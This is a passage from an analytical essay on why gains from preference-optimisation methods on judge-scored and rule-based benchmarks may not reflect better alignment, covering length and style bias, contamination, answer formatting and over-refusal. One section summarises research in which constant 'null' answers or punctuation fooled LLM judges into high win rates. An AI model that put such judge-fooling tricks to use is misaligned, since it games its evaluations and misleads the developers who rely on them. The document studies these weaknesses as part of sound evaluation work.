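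The competing explanation is that Qwen had memorised the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* used newly generated arithmetic problems to rule out memorisation, and only correct rewards consistently improved the model on them. This favours the memorisation explanation but doesn't exclude the first one, because a change in reasoning style may help less with long calculations than with the varied problems in MATH-500. Both explanations could also be partly right, since random rewards could strengthen a remembered answer in the same way as a habit of writing code.

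Researchers could run a similar control for preference optimisation by choosing at random which answer in each pair to mark as better. At the start of training, DPO's updates from such pairs cancel out on average. If scores still rose nearly as much as with real labels, the gain would have to come from something other than the preferences, and its size would probably depend on the model family.

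## When a repeatable gain is not better alignment

A gain can recur with every seed and on every model family and still come from the way a benchmark scores answers. For two methods A and B,

$$\text{observed gain} = \text{true gain} + (b_A - b_B) + e$$

Here $b_A$ and $b_B$ are the numbers of points by which the benchmark overstates the quality of A's and B's answers, and $e$ is random error. More prompts, seeds and models reduce $e$ but do not change the bias, $b_A - b_B$.

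Suppose methods A and B are equally good, but the judge's preference for A's style adds 3 points to A's score. A study with a standard error of 2 points would show a significant lead for A about a third of the time. A larger study with a standard error of 0.5 points would almost always show one, so it is more likely to lead to the wrong conclusion that A is better. A bias that favours both methods equally cancels out, so a judge's preference for long answers distorts the comparison only if one method produces longer answers.

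*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) argues that researchers have extensively tested judges for random error, by checking whether they repeat their verdicts, but have paid little attention to whether those verdicts measure the intended quality.

A lenient judge that accepts wrong answers can also be just as accurate as a strict one that rejects right answers. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten reasoning models classify 600 question-and-answer pairs as accurate or not. Changing the judge's design rarely affected its accuracy, but switching the judge model shifted leniency by up to 56.1 percentage points, and detailed instructions lowered it by 28.9 points. If one preference method produces more borderline answers than another, only the lenient judge will favour it.

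### Answer length

AlpacaEval's length control is the best-known attempt to remove a bias from a judge's scores. In the regression by Dubois and colleagues, with the baseline's constants absorbed into the model's own, the predicted chance of a win on instruction $x$ is

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\big(\theta + \phi \tanh(d) + \psi\gamma_x\big)$$

The term $\theta$ is the model's general strength against the baseline, and $d$ is the difference in length between the two answers, divided by its standard deviation. The coefficient $\phi$ measures how strongly the verdicts depend on length, $\gamma_x$ is the instruction's difficulty, and $\psi$ is the model's sensitivity to it. Because $\tanh$ flattens out, each further increase in length matters less. Setting the length difference to zero removes the middle term.

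If $\theta$ and $\psi$ are 0 and $\phi$ is 0.5, a model wins 59% of comparisons when its answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, and 62% when they are two standard deviations longer. Its length-controlled win rate is 50% in both cases.

Correcting for length can reverse a ranking. On the March 2024 leaderboard, a Mistral model trained with KTO had a raw win rate of 33.2%, against 23.6% for GPT-4, but its answers were nearly twice as long. After the correction, GPT-4 led 38.1% to 29.7%. The correction also raised the leaderboard's rank correlation with human votes on Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, although the evidence is only suggestive (p = 0.07).

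Length-controlled win rates still depend somewhat on length. When Dubois and colleagues asked Claude 2.1 for detailed answers instead of concise ones, its length-controlled win rate rose from 18.2% to 30.3%, while Mixtral's hardly changed. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), length instructions alone moved the win rate of a DPO-trained Llama 3 8B model between 23% and 29%. Some of these differences may be deserved, because a longer answer can contain more useful information. The regression uses only the lengths, so it can't separate useful information from padding.

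Length control also created a new weakness. Dubois and colleagues truncated most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only good answers that were about as long as the baseline's. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the regression attributed the losses to short length and predicted a win rate of 25.9% at equal length. Penalising large values of $\phi$ reduced this to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

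The regression does not correct for other biases, such as a preference for lists. Researchers could add terms for them, but only after someone has identified and measured them.

### Style

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) asked judges on Arena-Hard to rate style, correctness, completeness, safety and conciseness separately before giving an overall verdict. Across four judges, the average correlation with the overall score was 0.999 for style, 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness.

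Those correlations are weaker evidence of a bias towards style than they seem. A judge that rates an answer highly overall may also give it high marks on most individual criteria. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025) found that the scores for most criteria on Arena-Hard correlated with each other at above 0.93, which suggests that judges barely distinguish between the criteria.

A second experiment by Feuer and colleagues is more informative because they changed the answers themselves. They took one model's answers, altered every answer in one particular way and measured how much of its Arena-Hard score it lost:

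| Change to every answer | Share of the score lost |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| As short as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic, irritating tone | 96% |

The changes aren't equally large, since one wrong fact may affect a single sentence of a long answer, whereas sarcasm affects every sentence. People might also penalise the sarcastic answers just as heavily, but Feuer and colleagues had no human raters to check this. Even so, 13% is a small penalty for an important error in every answer. A preference method that made answers fuller and more polished could introduce new mistakes and still score higher on this benchmark.

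### Judge scores against knowledge and safety tests

Feuer and colleagues tested whether gains on Arena-Hard come with other improvements. They combined 19 existing benchmarks with known answers into three scores, for world knowledge, instruction following and safety, then applied five preference methods to a model already trained with SFT on UltraChat.

| Method | Arena-Hard | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety |
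|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 4.4 | 23.2 | 41.4 | 47.9 |
| KTO | 10.6 | 22.1 | 42.4 | 47.4 |
| ORPO | 11.5 | 23.6 | 42.9 | 43.1 |
| R-DPO | 13.6 | 21.7 | 39.6 | 47.4 |
| DPO | 13.8 | 21.4 | 39.4 | 46.8 |
| IPO | 15.7 | 21.3 | 38.6 | 48.5 |

All five methods at least doubled the Arena-Hard score, but the other scores moved by less than 5 points and often fell. The methods' ranking on Arena-Hard is almost the reverse of their rankings on knowledge and instruction following, with a rank correlation of −0.9 for each. A developer who chose by Arena-Hard would pick IPO, which came last on knowledge and instruction following but first on safety.

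Five methods are too few to establish a trade-off (two-sided p = 0.08 for the correlation), and the differences in instruction following are within sampling error. The 2.3-point gap in knowledge between ORPO and IPO is about six standard errors, so the choice of questions doesn't explain it. But each method appears to have been trained only once, so the gap could come from variation between training runs.

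Feuer and colleagues conclude that judges' preferences don't correlate with safety, knowledge or instruction following. Their results with DPO on other SFT datasets are more mixed. After SFT on the Magpie dataset, DPO raised Arena-Hard by 22.8 points, the largest gain in the study, and safety by 5.0 points, the largest safety gain. Knowledge scores fell by 1.0 to 1.8 points after DPO on all three SFT datasets.

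The UltraChat figures need checking because the paper's tables disagree. Another table gives the SFT model's Arena-Hard score as 9.2 instead of 4.4, and DPO's safety score as 48.5 instead of 46.8. With the higher safety score, DPO improved safety by 0.6 points; with the lower one, it reduced safety by 1.1.

The three scores are also rough stand-ins for alignment. Feuer and colleagues use world knowledge to measure honesty, but a model can know a fact and misstate it, or admit that it doesn't know one. Their safety score covers about 129,000 test items, and only 450 of them come from XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses harmless requests. If every item counts equally, as the reported error margins imply, a model's safety score would barely fall if it began refusing many harmless requests.

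### Constant answers that won

Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, tested how high a model could score without giving any useful answers. Their "null model" returned the same text to every prompt. Text that praised itself won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2. But text that confused the judge about which part of its input was the answer reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5%, compared with 57.5% for the best verified model. It also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard and 9.55 on MT-Bench, slightly above the best verified models on both.

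Length control made the result worse, raising the constant text's win rate from 76.9% to 86.5% because the text was short. Keeping the test prompts secret wouldn't have helped either, because Zheng and colleagues developed the text without using them.

The standard error of an 86.5% win rate on 805 prompts is only about 1.2 points, and the result doesn't depend on a training seed or a model family. It would therefore pass every statistical check for noise and look like a real achievement. The experiment shows that a judge's score can be far from the quality of the answers, but it doesn't imply that published gains are fake, because ordinary preference training is unlikely to produce such text.

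These attacks targeted a judge from 2023, and later work shows uneven progress. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that GPT-4o still accepted answers consisting only of punctuation as correct up to 35% of the time. Judges trained to resist such answers accepted almost none. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) introduced an automated test of judges under attack and found that robustness depended heavily on the judge model and the prompt template. A later survey, *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), reports that the test covered 15 attacks and 12 judge models, found weaknesses across model families, and showed that changing the template alone could change robustness by up to 40 percentage points.

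Researchers can catch the crudest failures by including a few empty or irrelevant answers in every evaluation. If these receive more than a negligible score, the judge's results for the real models need closer inspection.

### Answer format

Rule-based benchmarks have no judge to please, but a program must find the final answer before it can check it. Suppose a model solves a share $a$ of the problems and writes a share $f$ of its correct solutions in the required format. Its measured accuracy is then

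$$\text{accuracy} = a \times f$$

If a model solves 60% of mathematics problems and training raises $f$, the fraction of its answers in the required format, from 0.80 to 0.95, measured accuracy rises from 48% to 57%. This 9-point gain would recur with every seed and on every model that starts with the same formatting problem. It is useful to a developer whose software needs the format, but the model is no better at mathematics.

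Formatting contributed to SimPO's lead on GSM8K at 7 billion parameters. Li attributes SimPO's good formatting to its lack of a reference policy, but SFT has no reference policy either, and it had the worst formatting of the five methods at that size. At 3 billion parameters, SimPO's formatting was worse than DPO's.

Reporting scores under both strict and flexible matching exposes most such effects. Researchers can also report how many answers the scoring program could read. Accuracy on the readable answers alone isn't a safe substitute, because a model may format its answers correctly mainly on easy problems.

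### Benchmark contamination

Contamination means that test problems, or close copies of them, were in a model's training data. If a share $c$ of the problems are contaminated, a model's accuracy is

$$\text{accuracy} = c\,m + (1-c)\,a$$

where $m$ is its accuracy on the contaminated problems and $a$ its accuracy on the rest. Memorised answers don't always come out when the model generates text. Preference training may make the model more likely to produce them, perhaps by bringing its style closer to that of the source. If 30% of problems are contaminated and training raises $m$ from 60% to 90%, the score rises by 9 points with no change in $a$.

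All methods applied to one model start with the same memorised material, so contamination affects a comparison between them only if one method brings out more of that material than another. Contamination is more likely to distort comparisons with the starting model, and it may partly explain Qwen's gains from random rewards. The best check is to measure the gain on problems of the same kind and difficulty written after the model's release. If the gain is much smaller on those problems, memorisation is a likely cause.

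### Whether gains on GSM8K transfer

Li tested whether differences between methods carry over to other tasks. The 1.5-billion-parameter models were all trained on GSM8K problems, then tested on MATH and three general tests: ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag and WinoGrande. SGRPO, a version of GRPO, is reinforcement learning in which a program checks the answers.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH | Average of three general tests |
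|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Instruct model | 31.2 | – | 59.30 |
| SGRPO | 58.0 | 26.58 | 59.48 |
| SFT | 54.4 | 27.04 | 59.08 |
| IPO | 52.2 | – | 59.26 |
| KTO | 51.2 | 26.64 | 59.44 |
| DPO | 49.1 | 26.50 | 59.24 |
| SimPO | 38.7 | 26.72 | 59.01 |

The best and worst methods were 19.3 points apart on GSM8K, 0.54 on MATH and 0.47 on the general tests. Li describes the two smaller gaps as 36-fold and 41-fold compressions and concludes that the choice of method matters mainly on the trained task.

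The ratios mean little, because dividing 19.3 by a number that may be pure noise could give almost any large ratio. With 5,000 problems, each MATH score has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so a spread of 0.54 is consistent with no difference between the methods. The average of the general tests has a standard error of about 0.7 points.

One reading is that the methods taught the models only to do GSM8K problems. SimPO's results support this. It scored 15.7 points below SFT on GSM8K but only 0.3 below on MATH, which also requires arithmetic. If SimPO had damaged the model's arithmetic in general, its MATH score should have dropped too. Li's settings also imply only about 150 training updates, which may be enough to change how a model handles one type of problem but not much else.

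The other reading is that the tests can't detect what changed. This is more plausible for the general tests, which are multiple-choice. The software compares the probabilities of fixed options instead of having the model write an answer, so a change in how the model explains its reasoning may not affect the score. It is less plausible for MATH, where the model writes solutions. Gorbatovski and colleagues found differences of several points between groups of methods on a subset of MATH after training larger Qwen models on more varied maths data.

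The first reading therefore fits the MATH results better, but Li gives no MATH score for the untrained model. A small spread between methods could mean that none of them improved MATH, or that all of them improved it by the same amount. One evaluation of the untrained model would show which. Li also reports no contamination check and only one run per method on MATH.

Neither reading is much evidence about alignment, since none of these tests measures honesty or safety. The tests do show that a 19-point difference on one benchmark can be very small on a related one.

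### Evidence for better alignment

A blind human comparison would address several of these problems. People would see two answers to the same prompt in random order, without knowing which method produced which. If people truly prefer one method's answers 55% of the time, about 780 prompts give an 80% chance of a significant result. If they prefer them 60% of the time, about 200 prompts give the same chance.

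Human annotators also tend to favour long answers, which is why AlpacaEval's developers originally left length uncorrected. Annotators should therefore check facts separately from giving their preference, with access to sources and enough time to use them. Comparing answers of similar length also helps. Feuer and colleagues found that human votes on Chatbot Arena correlated with two collections of fixed-answer tests at 0.65 and 0.68, compared with 0.51 and 0.40 for Arena-Hard. These figures suggest that popularity and tested ability can differ even when people vote, but they cover only eight models, too few to show that human votes are a better guide than Arena-Hard.

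Mahadik and colleagues recommend targeted human assessment before important deployment decisions when two judges rank configurations differently. Their own study used only model judges.

If researchers use model judges, at least one should be unrelated to the source of the preference labels. GPT-4 rated the answers in UltraFeedback, and versions of GPT-4 are also the usual judges for AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. A method that fits UltraFeedback more closely may therefore be learning what GPT-4 tends to rate highly. A gain that persists with a judge from another developer is stronger evidence of better alignment, especially on prompts that nobody used for tuning.

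Honesty and harmlessness need their own tests. An honesty test should check whether a model admits uncertainty and keeps to the truth when a user pushes for a false answer, as well as how many facts it knows. Harmlessness tests need to be paired with a test for over-refusal (refusing harmless requests), because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on harmful requests.

Suppose model A refuses 98% of harmful requests and 20% of harmless ones, while model B refuses 95% and 3%. A scores higher on a test of harmlessness alone. If 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful, A would answer two of them and refuse 1,980 harmless requests, while B would answer five and refuse 297. Which model is better depends on how much damage the three extra harmful answers could do, and a single combined score would hide that trade-off.

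Feuer and colleagues propose calling one model better aligned than another only if it is significantly better on all three of their measures. None of their five preference methods met this standard when compared with the SFT model. ORPO came closest on knowledge and instruction following, scoring slightly higher than the SFT model on both, but its safety score was 4.8 points lower.
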